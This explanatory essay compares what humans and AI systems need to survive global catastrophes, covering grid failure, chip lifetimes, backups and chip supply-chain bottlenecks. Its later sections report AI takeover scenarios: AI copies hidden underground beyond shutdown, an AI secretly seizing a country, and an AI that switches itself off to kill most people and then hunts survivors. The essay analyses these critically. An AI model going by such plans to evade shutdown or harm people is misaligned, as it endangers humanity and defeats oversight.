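# How vulnerable AI systems and humans are to global catastrophes

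## What people and AI systems each need to survive

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity or ends industrial civilisation worldwide. The usual candidates are nuclear war, pandemics and extreme solar storms. Researchers mostly study how many people such events would kill and whether the survivors could rebuild. The spread of AI systems (trained models together with the software and hardware that run them) raises the further question of whether the same events would also stop the machines. AI systems need electricity, cooling and spare parts, all of which millions of people currently supply. They do not need food or air, and human diseases cannot infect them. Some catastrophes might therefore kill people without damaging the machines, and others might wreck the machines while most people survived.

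### After a plague

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, defined "self-sufficient AI" by imagining a plague that kills every human while the data centres are still running. AI systems would be self-sufficient if, with their chips, robots and power plants, they could keep making copies of themselves afterwards. She thinks today's systems clearly lack the abilities this would take. What would be left of them a week, a year and ten years after such a plague?

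If nobody ran the power plants, electricity would fail first. One of the more detailed public estimates of how fast comes from *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, a question-and-answer column in The Straight Dope by Una, who drew on many months spent in power-plant control rooms. According to the column, a coal plant had an alarm that needed an operator's response every one to three hours, and its bunkers held enough coal for between 8 hours and a little over a day. Many coal plants would shut themselves down within 12 to 18 hours if left alone. Gas plants would stop when the pipelines lost pressure, after perhaps one to three days. Nuclear plants might keep running for a few days to a week, and hydroelectric dams for days or weeks.

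The grid as a whole would fail before its sturdiest plants, because every plant that shuts down unbalances the others. Una guessed that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24 hours, and that by the end of a week only a few abandoned sites would still be supplying power. That guess dates from a time when coal generated about 51% of American electricity, far more than it does now. A grid with more wind and solar power might fail in a different order, but it would still have nobody to balance it.

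Most data centre operators rely on diesel standby generators when the grid fails, according to Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026). The institute's design standard calls for at least 12 hours of fuel on site, according to the trade magazine Mission Critical. Nobody would be there to refill the tanks, and National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) estimated that most untended diesel generators would run for one or two days, and put their failure rate at 40%. The same article said that microgrids, small local networks with their own solar panels or wind turbines, batteries and automatic controls, could run alone for days, weeks or "possibly even years". However, it was arguing for microgrids and gave no calculation to support the claim that they could run for years.

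This assumes that everyone dies at once, but a plague would kill more slowly. Una thought that with warning, operators could split the grid into islands, switch off whole districts and disable the less important alarms. Coal plants keep perhaps 45 to 60 days of fuel on site. A nuclear plant might run for a year or more before it needed refuelling, and a dam could generate power until an essential part broke. It is unclear whether dying operators would spend their last weeks on these preparations.

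After a week without people, nearly every data centre has shut down, unless the last operators prepared. After a year, a few near a dam or on a good microgrid might still be running if their cooling has kept working. After ten years, probably none are. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that a GPU (the graphics processor that does most AI computation) lasts about five to seven years, and nobody is left to make new ones. Many disks and tapes remain, and some are still readable.

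### Four levels of survival

Whether AI survives the plague depends on what counts as survival. If a readable copy of a model is enough, AI survives for as long as the disk or tape keeps its data. If a system has to be running, AI survives the first day or week but then shuts down almost everywhere. People who disagree about whether AI would outlast humanity are sometimes talking about different levels of survival, of which four are worth distinguishing.

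A *stored copy endures* when a model's files stay intact on some medium. This requires no power or staff, but the model can't do anything until someone or something loads the files onto a working computer.

A *system keeps running* when it has continuous electricity and cooling. NVIDIA, which makes most AI chips, says one of its Blackwell Ultra processors can hold a model with more than 300 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) while drawing at most 1,400 watts. Solar panels and batteries could power that processor and the computer around it. One such machine would be enough to keep an AI running, but only until a part failed that nobody could replace.

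A *machine population* is all the running AI systems together with the chips, robots, power plants and factories that sustain them. It *repairs itself* when the AI systems, working through robots, can mend and eventually replace whatever wears out, including the power lines and buildings as well as the chips. Cotra compares this work to what a living body constantly does to hold off decay.

Finally, a machine population *grows* when it can add to its own numbers. At first, the systems might do this through software, by making smaller versions of themselves so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Cotra expects those savings to run out, after which growth requires mining quartz, slicing silicon wafers, etching chips and building power stations. A population could in principle maintain its existing equipment without being able to add to it, and would then be limited to what humans had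 left.

Human survival also has levels, though they do not match those for AI systems exactly. Individuals may live through the catastrophe. A breeding population may persist, which requires enough men and women of reproductive age, near enough to find each other, with enough food to raise children. Civilisation may recover, with cities, specialised trades and eventually industry. The nearest human equivalent to a stored copy of an AI system is a frozen embryo, which needs a freezer and later a living woman to carry it.

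*Collapse* is the end of industrial civilisation with people still alive, while *extinction* is the death of every human being. If a plague spared one person in a thousand, about eight million of the world's roughly eight billion people would survive. That would be an unprecedented global catastrophe, and civilisation would very likely collapse, but humans would not be extinct. People lived without industry for nearly all of human history, and some of the survivors could do so again.

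AI systems have no similar fallback, because there is no pre-industrial way to make a processor. A collapse that left millions of people farming could stop every running AI system, and stored copies could not run until the survivors' descendants built computers again. With today's machines, human survival therefore requires much less than keeping AI running. This would reverse only for a population of machines that could do its own repairs, because human extinction alone would not stop it.

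### Food, power, heat and repair

A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 97 watts on average, close to the power of an old-fashioned light bulb. Someone doing physical work uses perhaps 50% more. AI accelerators, which are GPUs and similar chips built for AI, use much more, and their power use has grown with each generation. NVIDIA gives maximum figures of 700 watts for its Hopper chips, 1,200 for Blackwell and 1,400 for Blackwell Ultra. An unofficial figure reported by Tom's Hardware for the current generation, Rubin, is 2,300 watts, up from the 1,800 NVIDIA first announced (*Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*).

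Each chip also needs power for its share of the surrounding processors, networking and cooling. NVIDIA's page for the Vera Rubin rack lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt site, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU with everything included. The chips probably run below their 2.3-kilowatt ceiling much of the time, because running at it around the clock would leave only 8 of the 100 megawatts for everything else. One accelerator at such a site uses as much power as about 25 people get from food, and the whole site uses as much as a million people get.

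The comparison slightly understates people's energy use, because someone in a rich country uses far more energy on heating, transport and growing food than they get from eating. In an emergency, people could give up most of that extra use, but they would still need food.

Interruptions in supply matter as much as the quantity supplied. A person can live for weeks without food by drawing on fat and muscle, but then dies. A processor stops as soon as it loses power, but it will usually restart when power returns, even a year later, if damp, heat or a voltage surge has not damaged it in the meantime.

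Cooling is the other constant requirement, because nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design* (Van Geet and Sickinger, 2024), written for American federal data centres, gives the industry's recommended range for the air entering a server as 18 to 27°C. The most tolerant class of equipment may run at 5 to 45°C, but manufacturers test that wider range only for whether the equipment works, not for whether it stays reliable. When the intake air warms from about 25 to 33°C, a server's fans may also spin 30% faster and use more than twice the electricity. Many of the densest machines now use liquid, which can be much warmer than air and still cool them. NVIDIA lists an inlet temperature of 45°C for the Vera Rubin rack.

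| | A person | A data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | About 100 W, as food; can go weeks without | About 2.5 kW per current accelerator, as electricity; stops at once without it |
| Temperature | Body near 37°C; clothes, fire and shelter make most climates liveable | Intake air of 18–27°C for reliable running; the hardiest equipment works from 5 to 45°C |
| Water | A few litres a day to drink, and far more to grow food | Little or none with dry coolers; a steady supply where cooling works by evaporation |
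| Air | Oxygen, without a break | No oxygen for the chips; air or liquid to carry heat away, low pollution, humidity of roughly 8–70% |
| Repair | Heals most small injuries unaided | Technicians with spare parts |
| Replacement | A child grows up in 15 to 20 years | New processors about every 5 to 7 years, from factories in several countries |
| Reproduction | Two adults, food and time | Software copies itself in minutes onto spare hardware; new hardware takes mines, chip factories and power stations |

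AI systems' needs for energy, water and air are fairly easy to meet. They don't need farmland, and a site with dry coolers and its own solar panels could operate in a desert. The needs in the last three rows are harder to meet.

The human body can heal injuries such as a cut finger without replacement parts, using material from food that can be grown almost anywhere with soil and rain. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has covered robots and self-driving cars for years, emphasizes this point in his debate with Cotra. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* contrasts a human body, which with the right inputs can work for 10, 20 or 30 years in all sorts of conditions, with a prototype robot, which might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Lee doubts that conventional manufacturers know how to make anything like a self-repairing cell, though he isn't certain.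 Cotra suspects that sufficiently capable AI might get around the problem with technology closer to biology.

A chip with a burnt-out circuit has to be replaced, and AI Impacts describes the supply chain for chips as one of the most complicated ever created, with a few key companies at each step and the steps scattered around the world. Robots could in principle do the work that technicians do now, but robots also break, and they contain chips. Repairing and reproducing machines as they are built today therefore takes something close to a world economy, whereas a group of humans can do both for itself in a village.

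### How the main catastrophes do their damage

After a large nuclear exchange, burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot would dim and cool the surface for years, causing a *nuclear winter*. Harvests would fail, and most of the deaths would be from hunger, many of them in countries that were not bombed.

A *pandemic* spreads from person to person across most of the world. It kills people and keeps others from work because they are ill, nursing relatives or afraid to leave home. It does not damage power plants or chip factories, but it may leave them without the people who run them.

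The Sun occasionally throws out a cloud of magnetised gas, which can cause a *geomagnetic storm* if it hits the Earth's magnetic field. During a storm the field fluctuates, driving currents through long power lines and into the big transformers at their ends. The transformers can overheat, or the grid's voltage can collapse and black out whole regions.

A *high-altitude electromagnetic pulse* is produced when a nuclear weapon explodes above the atmosphere. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of the thin air below. These electrons curve in the Earth's magnetic field and give off a burst of radio energy that can induce damaging voltages in wires and circuits over a very wide area. A slower pulse follows and affects long power lines much as a solar storm does.

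A person on the ground would not feel the solar storm or the pulse. The harm would come later, as the services that depend on the grid failed. National Geographic reported that San Diego's sewage pumps backed up in less than 12 hours when southern California lost power in 2011. A grid researcher it consulted thought the most pressing danger of a long blackout was the loss of tap water.

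## The case that machines would outlast people

The argument that machines would outlast people starts from the fact that the two share few physical needs. Its five premises support different levels of survival.

1. Machines need neither crops nor breathable air. If harvests failed worldwide, a computer with its own power supply could keep running.
2. Pathogens do not infect machines. After a plague, systems could keep running for as long as their power lasted.
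3. AI systems are easy to copy, and the copies can sit in many places at once. A catastrophe would have to reach all of them to destroy the last one. This supports only the survival of stored copies.
4. AI systems can stop and start again. A stored copy can wait out a disaster and run afterwards, if there is a computer to run it on.
5. Machines can work where people cannot, such as in a vacuum, on the sea floor or beside a melted reactor. A system there could keep running after the places where people live had become deadly, and robots that tolerate such conditions could help with repairs.

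A catastrophe could wipe out humanity just by taking away one thing that everybody depends on, everywhere, for long enough. Wiping out AI would require destroying every working machine and every readable copy, and stopping anyone or anything from building new machines. An AI system could in principle return after decades in which nothing ran, whereas humans have almost no way back from extinction. However, none of the five premises is that machines can repair themselves or reproduce, and a system needs repair to keep running beyond the life of its chips.

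### Dormant machines and backed-up minds

Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, describes a future society of "digital life forms", AI systems that have become self-sustaining. He argues that most living things have to stay active and keep consuming resources because they cannot resume once they stop. A digital individual, which is essentially an ordinary computer, can save its state as data, go dormant (Yamakawa calls this "temporary death") and later restart "on the same type of hardware". He expects most members of such a society to be dormant, which would let it survive on very few resources.

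A dormant individual can restart only if the right hardware is available, so Yamakawa's society keeps some members permanently active to see to this. They look after the stored data, reactivate individuals when necessary and pass on science and technology. If a catastrophe stopped them too, nobody would be left to restart the others.

Some living things can revive from dormancy with less help than a stored model needs. In 2005, researchers in Israel germinated a date palm seed that was about 2,000 years old. It needed soil, water, hormones and fertiliser, but unlike a model file, the seed contained the machinery to build its own body.

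In *Life revolution scenario*, Yamakawa and Matsuo propose that humans hand control of technology to a society of digital life, partly because they think it would last longer. They take the universal goal of life to be the "survival of information", and organic bodies to be only one way of achieving it. The information must be useful in the future as well as preserved, so a tape that nobody ever reads would not meet their standard. They concede that current digital technology cannot sustain itself without human help.

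People might gain some of the same advantages if they could become software. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way. They write that this would allow backup copies and "digital immortality" if emulation proves possible and affordable and if people can settle their worries about personal identity.

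John Smart was much more confident in a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that once we can preserve and emulate minds, they will be as impervious to existential risks "as is the entire network of backups", and that those risks become negligible with copies both on and off Earth. The first claim is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how robust the network would be. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* discusses a book by the economist Robin Hanson in which emulated minds might all live in a few giant cities, and points out that a few big bombs could then kill the entire population. Whoever pays for the computers may prefer to keep the minds together, even though copying makes it possible to spread them out.

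In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that copying could make AI systems very numerous. He assumes a human-level system that takes 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computation used for training would then be enough to run the system for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The computers that trained it could therefore run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware. Karnofsky thinks a huge population of AIs might fit in a relatively small space, "potentially underground", where people would struggle to shut it down.

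Hiding that many copies may be hard. If a current accelerator does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, it could run ten copies, so 300 million copies would need 30 million accelerators. At 2.5 kilowatts each, they would draw 75 gigawatts, roughly the output of 75 large nuclear reactors, and an underground site would have to get rid of all of it as heat. Better chips and software would reduce the power needed, perhaps by a lot.

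Karnofsky's AIs also recruit human allies, buy property and rent servers, so at least at first they depend on a working human economy. His post is about whether AIs could win a conflict with people, and he does not claim that they could carry on after some other disaster had destroyed that economy.

### How many copies are enough

Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, calculated how well copying can protect something from chance losses. Suppose each copy has a fixed chance µ of disappearing in any year, independently of the others, and the survivors quickly replace any that are lost. The chance of losing all N copies in the same year is then µ^N. With a 5% annual risk, a single copy would more likely than not disappear within 14 years, whereas the chance of losing ten copies in the same year is about one in ten trillion.

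Any fixed number of copies still fails eventually, because a constant risk, however small, adds up to near-certainty over enough time. The number of copies therefore has to grow, but it can grow extremely slowly. If N(t) is the number of copies in year t, the chance of surviving forever is the product of the chances of surviving each year:

P = (1 − µ^N(1)) × (1 − µ^N(2)) × (1 − µ^N(3)) × …

This product stays above zero if the yearly risks shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. Sandberg and Armstrong show that this happens when N(t) grows as the logarithm of time, to any base between 1 and 1/µ. At a 5% risk, any base below 20 works, so adding one copy each time the elapsed time grows tenfold is enough. Someone who kept one copy for nine years, two from year 10, three from year 100 and so on would have about a 40% chance of never losing them all.

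That result relies on somebody replacing the lost copies, and after a catastrophe there may be nobody to do it. If the 5% risk continued without replacement, ten copies would have an even chance of all being gone after about 53 years. A hundred copies would reach that point after about 97 years and a thousand after about 142, so each tenfold increase adds only about 45 years.

The copies also have to fail independently. Sandberg and Armstrong find that a modest number of extra copies can make up for risks that are only partly shared. However, they expect "common-mode" risks, which affect every copy alike, to dominate in practice, and past a certain point extra copies don't reduce these. Stored AI models share such a risk because they all need computers to run. Spreading them over a hundred vaults protects against fire and flood, but none of the copies can be used if no working computer is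 left.

### A model in a vault

If every computer that could run a model failed, how long its files lasted in a vault would depend on the storage medium. A worn solid-state drive may start to lose data after a year or so without power, although a new one usually keeps it much longer. Hard disks often last several years and sometimes a decade or two. Manufacturers rate archive tape for about 30 years in a cool, dry store.

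Film can last much longer. NextDraft's *Backup Plan* quotes a Bloomberg report on an archive of open-source software stored on film reels in an Arctic cave. GitHub, the code-hosting company behind the archive, put 21 terabytes on 186 reels in 2020 and hopes they will last 1,000 years. Nobody has observed such film for nearly that long, so estimates of its lifetime rely on tests that speed up ageing with heat. At the archive's density, a model with 300 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would fit on about six reels. A vault could therefore plausibly preserve a large model for centuries.

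To run the model again, someone would first need a device that could read the files. According to the Bloomberg report, survivors could see the film's contents with a magnifying glass. That would be fine for a page of instructions, but copying 600 gigabytes by eye at ten bits a second would take about 15,000 years of nonstop work, so they would need an automatic scanner. Tape needs a drive, and tape drives usually read only their own generation and at most one or two before it, so a tape can easily remain intact after the last drive that could read it has failed.

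The finders would also have to know how the files arrange the numbers, and they would need the key if the company had encrypted the files. File formats can become unreadable quickly. ENR's *The Ultimate Data Backup System* describes a book with a sketch dated 1912 that was still perfectly legible, and some computer files that could not be opened although they were only about ten years old.

An archivist would also have to save the program that turns the stored numbers into a working model. Its core can be under a thousand lines of code, so the archivist could put it on the film as plain text, along with an explanation of the file format.

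The computer would be the hardest thing to replace. Running a model is mostly multiplication and addition, which doesn't require a modern accelerator but does require a fast machine. A model that uses all 300 billion of its parameters does about 600 billion operations for each word or piece of a word. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of 1976, managed at most 160 million a second. The arithmetic for one word would have taken it over an hour, and fetching the parameters from storage would have taken longer. A rebuilding society that could make a Cray-1 might need decades more progress in chip-making before the vault was of much use.

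If some people survived, their descendants might eventually do all this, provided they knew about the vault and thought it worth the effort. If everyone died, robots would have to do it, and they would have no AI to direct them if the only remaining AI was in the vault.

### Machines that run unattended

Some machines have worked for decades without a visit from a technician. AMSAT-OSCAR 7, a small amateur radio satellite, stopped working in 1981 when its batteries failed. In 2002 it started working again without repair, probably because a short circuit in the batteries had cleared, and after that it ran directly from its solar panels whenever it was in sunlight. This is good evidence that a machine can restart by itself after 21 years, although this one only receives radio signals and sends them out again.

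The two Voyager probes, which left Earth in 1977, were still sending data from beyond the planets more than 45 years later. The rover Opportunity's mission on Mars, where a person could not breathe, was planned to last 90 Martian days. The rover worked for over 14 years, until a dust storm cut off its sunlight in 2018.

The probes and the rover had plenty of help from people on Earth, though no technicians were nearby. After a memory chip on Voyager 1 failed in late 2023, the probe sent unreadable data for about five months, until engineers worked out how to move the affected code elsewhere. People also planned Opportunity's drives, which covered about 45 kilometres in all those years.

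These machines can last so long partly because they do so little. Each Voyager had about 470 watts of electrical power at launch, a third of what one Blackwell Ultra processor can draw. The supply falls by about 4 watts a year, so NASA has gradually switched off instruments and heaters to keep the probes going. The computers on each probe have about 70 kilobytes of memory, and a 600-gigabyte AI model would need more than eight million times as much.

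Voyager's engineers also chose slow, rugged parts and included spares, whereas AI companies choose chips for speed and expect to replace them. Someone could probably build a slow, rugged AI computer that ran unattended for decades. But it would still depend on a fixed stock of parts because, like every spacecraft so far, it couldn't make new chips.

Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, tried to estimate what machines would need to sustain themselves. He listed 21 technologies, including self-repair, spare parts, energy supply, resource acquisition and self-replication, and asked ChatGPT and Gemini to rate how hard each would be with and without human help. Four of the five runs put self-replication without people more than a century away.

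The fifth run, one of two with Gemini, reversed the whole ranking and made space without humans the easiest setting, with most of the technologies only a few decades away. Yamakawa suggests reasons why this might be right, such as abundant sunlight and a stable environment. But satellites in low orbit pass in and out of the Earth's shadow about every 90 minutes, which causes large temperature swings, and radiation damages electronics. Because the two Gemini runs gave opposite rankings, the ratings are probably unreliable as forecasts, and Yamakawa also warns against trusting them too much.

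His list is more useful than the ratings. The hardware on it includes power supplies, spare parts, raw materials and semiconductor factories, all of which depend on human workers today. Machines do not depend on biology, as the five premises show, but they still need industry.

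## The case that machines would fail without people

Because today's machines depend on human workers, anything that killed the workers would eventually stop the machines. The AI Impacts post *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* applies this argument to a hostile AI. TAI, or transformative AI, is roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

The post responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. He wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with such a system might look like everybody on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts points out that both sides can lose a conflict. If everybody dropped dead in a world like today's, nobody would run the power plants, replace broken parts or make new chips, so the AI would stop too.

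Much of this work also relies on *tacit knowledge*, the skill that experienced workers have but haven't written down. Engineers pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it hard to copy. Even TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had trouble transferring its own methods. In 2023 it delayed opening a factory in Arizona by about a year because it couldn't find enough workers with the experience to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan. An AI that had read every manual might therefore still be unable to run a chip factory.

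AI Impacts claims that today's machines could not last without people, and that an AI with long-term plans would have good reason not to kill everyone too early. The second claim is about the AI's motives, so only the first matters after a plague or a war that no AI started.

### Could an AI learn the work first?

One of the four objections AI Impacts considers is that a very capable AI could work out how to run the supply chain by itself. AI Impacts accepts that it might, but thinks the AI could be confident of this only after testing its skills in practice, and that killing everyone before then would be a reckless gamble. Robots with hands as good as ours would help, but they would also need the skill to use them, since most people have such hands and can't repair a transformer.

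The AI might do its tests while people were still alive. AI Impacts replies that people would notice an AI making semiconductors or running its own grid much more easily than one lying about its goals. That is true if the AI has to practise in secret, but companies already want to automate factories and power plants to save money, so an AI might get all the practice it needed as part of its job.

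An AI could also force or persuade skilled people to keep working until it had learned what they know. AI Impacts thinks this would be harder than manipulating a small group, because the workers are spread across the world and the AI would need all the relevant ones to cooperate. But they already work for wages, so an AI with enough money might only have to keep paying them.

The remaining objection is that the AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts admits that its argument assumes an AI with long-term goals, which it would have to survive to pursue. An AI without such goals would also have less reason to seize power and kill people. Still, some humans commit murder-suicide, and AI Impacts doesn't rule out that an AI could do something similar.

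One reader of the post objected that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would already have made itself independent of people. This may be right for an AI that is far better than humans at everything. But a less capable AI might be able to kill people without being able to run an economy, since releasing a deadly virus takes much less equipment than making a processor.

Another reader worried about a weaker AI that seizes data centres and networks without thinking ahead. It causes enough damage to bring down society, then later needs maintenance that nobody is available to do. Such an AI could not survive the catastrophe it caused, but its dependence on people would not protect them, because it would discover that dependence too late.

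A critical commenter on the post agrees that an AI would need people for more than zero days, and calls the exact length of time an interesting question. But the commenter argues that AI Impacts exaggerates these problems because it never tries to solve them from the AI's side, and so misses obvious partial fixes.

### Reasons to keep people alive

If AI needs people, it has a reason to preserve them. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema magazine, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare AI's dependence on humans to our dependence on the plants that produce our oxygen. They write that one species drives another extinct by competing with it for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by changing the climate or its habitat. They think none of these applies to current AI, because people supply its energy, materials and chips.

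The essay lists what would have to run without people before a superintelligent AI could regard them as superfluous. The list includes mining, global shipping, power plants, chip factories, data centres, internet cables and the logistics that connect them. Richards and his co-authors expect automating all of this to take a long time, partly because robotics advances more slowly than software, and they think each major step would give people a chance to intervene. However, the companies that profit from each step may not want to stop.

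The comparison with plants also suggests that an AI might look after only the workers it needed. People need plants, but they have cleared huge areas of forest while carefully looking after wheat and rice. If an AI needed 80 million workers, it might look after only 1% of humanity.

The essay mentions that the spread of plants in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, may have helped cause a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species. An AI could likewise do great harm unintentionally, including to the people who maintained it.

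In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his 2026 book, the biophysicist Stock argues that even a fairly dim AI would want to keep people, because they are cheap and already spend their working lives building server farms, power stations and chip factories. He doesn't expect AI to exterminate humanity, but he describes how it might. It would wait about 100 years while people built robots to run the factories, and then switch itself off everywhere. Stock guesses that 95% of people would die within months because they could no longer live without technology. The AI would then restart and hunt down the survivors.

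He assumes that nearly all the technology would be in excellent condition when the AI returned. This is doubtful after even a few years without maintenance, because batteries go flat, pipes corrode and basements flood. Restarting a power grid that has shut down also requires power stations that can start without outside electricity. Some machines would have to keep running to do the maintenance and end the shutdown, like the permanently active members of Yamakawa's digital society.

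A forum post, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, says that an AI could kill everybody and itself without robots, but would need robots to rule a world without humans. It describes a scenario in which an AI secretly takes over one country and has robots build more robots there. The post names chip factories as the main difficulty and gives a rough guess that the work might take about a year. That looks very optimistic, since experienced companies usually need two years or more to build a single advanced chip factory. The post also says the robot economy would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy, which would be hard to hide.

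### The first week without operators

If everyone died suddenly and no AI had prepared for it, the power would fail. Engineers have observed some of the steps by which this would happen, but much of the timing is guesswork.

The best real-world evidence is the North American blackout of August 2003. Una notes that more than 265 power plants shut down within a few hours, even though operators worked hard to prevent it. Their quick action kept an "island" of the grid running in western New York. It supplied nearly 6,000 megawatts, and operators used it to restart the rest of the system days later. Without people, a similar fault would probably spread further, and nobody would restart the grid.

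A single power plant can be much more reliable than the grid. Una once worked at a gas plant with simple turbines that ran essentially unattended for three days at a time. The operators lowered the output at night and raised it in the morning. In between, they spent much of their time reading or tying fishing flies.

| Time | What happens | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 hours after the last operator leaves | A typical coal plant raises a critical alarm that nobody answers | Una's experience in control rooms |
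| 4–6 hours | Scattered blackouts begin | Una's guess |
| 12–24 hours | The grid becomes unstable, and most of the United States and Canada goes dark | Una's guess |
| 1–3 days | Gas pipelines lose pressure, possibly sooner if their controls lose power | Estimates by experts whom Una asked |
| About 12 hours to 2 days after the grid fails | Most standby generators run out of fuel or break down | A design standard for fuel and a rough estimate of running time |
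| Minutes after cooling stops | Densely packed servers overheat and switch themselves off | Experience of real cooling failures |
| 1 week after the last operator leaves | Only a few abandoned sites still have power | Una's guess |

Nuclear plants may not last as long as Una's estimate of a few days to a week. Two operators gave that estimate for a plant running unattended, but nuclear plants usually shut down when the grid they feed collapses. They then need electricity from diesel generators or elsewhere to keep their fuel cool. Canada's CANDU reactors also need refuelling almost every day while running, and would lose power within a week or so without it.

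Data centres would lose cooling and electricity together, because the same generators power the pumps, fans and chips. If the cooling failed first, most servers would switch themselves off before the heat did permanent damage. By the end of the first week, nearly all the chips would be off, but most would still work.

### How long the chips would last

How useful those chips would be to a surviving AI depends on how quickly they break. Suppose that a fixed fraction f of the remaining chips fails permanently each year, and that nobody makes new ones. If there are N₀ chips at the start, the number left after t years is:

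N(t) = N₀(1 − f)^t

The half-life, the time until half of them have failed, is ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − f). Starting with a million chips, three possible failure rates give these results:

| Annual failure rate | Half-life | Left after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 774,000 | 599,000 | 358,000 | 77,000 |
| 9% | 7.3 years | 624,000 | 389,000 | 152,000 | 9,000 |
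| 20% | 3.1 years | 328,000 | 107,000 | 12,000 | 14 |

These rates are assumptions, because nobody has run a data centre for years without maintenance. AI Impacts' lifetime of five to seven years would correspond to an annual rate of 9–13% if half the chips had failed by then. But chips may physically last longer than they stay in commercial use, because companies often replace working chips with newer ones that do more for the same electricity. People who expect AI to outlast humanity tend to think GPUs could last for decades with clean air and good cooling. A half-life of 20 years would mean losing about 3.4% a year.

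The formula also treats an old chip as no more likely to fail than a new one. Real equipment wears out, so the numbers for 50 years are probably too high. Fans, pumps and power supplies may fail before the chips do, and a chip is no use without them. But chips stored in a cool, dry warehouse should last much longer than chips that run hot every day.

Reports of frequent failures in AI data centres can make the hardware seem more fragile than it is, because many of them describe interruptions. A software bug or a loose cable can stop a job without permanently damaging anything. In a large training run, one fault can also halt thousands of chips working together. If 16,000 chips failed at 9% a year, about four would break each day, and these failures alone would stop the run about every six hours. Yet 91% of the chips would still work a year later. An AI that needed only one chip could run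 for years without a hardware failure.

Simple repairs would make a large difference. At the same 9% rate, only 47% of servers with eight chips would still have all eight working after a year. If robots could move working chips from broken servers into others, nearly all the surviving chips could stay in use. Moving chips is much easier than making them, but it would only slow the decline.

### Where the chip supply chain is narrowest

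A machine population would need new chips to last indefinitely. Chip-making starts with very pure silicon, which manufacturers melt in crucibles made from very pure quartz. Most of that quartz comes from mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Other factories slice the silicon into wafers, and two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, make about half of the world's wafers.

The next bottleneck is lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on the wafers. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. ASML gets the mirrors for these machines from a single German company, Zeiss. TSMC makes most advanced chips, and nearly all the fast memory that sits beside AI processors comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A machine population could lose its supply of new AI chips if any one of these steps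 stopped for long enough.

Cheap materials can also be bottlenecks. Chip factories use helium to cool wafers and EUV machines, to find leaks in vacuum chambers and to carry reactive chemicals. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* reports no workable substitute for any of these uses. A physicist quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) said that neon could do the cooling but might cost 10,000 times as much. Most hard drives of 10 terabytes or more are also filled with helium, so a shortage affects storage too.

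Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium in 2025. Production at its Ras Laffan complex stopped on 2 March 2026 after Iranian strikes, and the war also closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Qatar ships its exports. South Korea had imported 64.7% of its helium from Qatar in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* that nearly 88% of Taiwan's rare-gas imports had come from Qatar, up from 46% four years earlier.

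A helium consultant warned in March that if the outage lasted more than about two weeks, distributors might have to move their cryogenic equipment and find new suppliers, which could take months. Prices rose by 40–100%. By July, the United States was the largest supplier of helium and similar gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

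In November, Marketplace reported that about 30% of the world's supply was still missing. Polar Semiconductor, an American chipmaker, said one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries. But a chemist who studies the problem had not heard of any company shutting its plants, and SK Hynix had said earlier in the year that there was almost no chance the shortage would affect it.

The chip industry coped for at least eight months with losing almost a third of the supply of a material it can't replace. It managed because companies had stockpiles and people found other suppliers and rerouted shipments. If everyone died, the whole supply would stop and nobody would be left to reroute shipments.

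Truthdig's *$9 Trillion Collapse Machine* describes how one shortage can cause another. Indonesia cut back its mining of copper and nickel, which chips and data centres need, partly because it was short of the sulphur used to process ore. Craig Tindale, a former Oracle executive, told Truthdig that the loss of one component can bring down a whole supply chain. The helium shortage suggests that his claim is too pessimistic when the rest of the economy is working, but it is more plausible after a global catastrophe, when many components would run out at once.

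### Could the machines manage with what was left?

Critics of this case accept that AI would eventually need new chips but argue that it might have decades to learn how to make them. An AI with a large stock of chips would only need to be confident that it could produce more before the stock ran out. Better software would give it extra time. If 9% of chips failed each year, each doubling in software efficiency would make up for 7.3 years of losses, because half as many chips could then do the same work.

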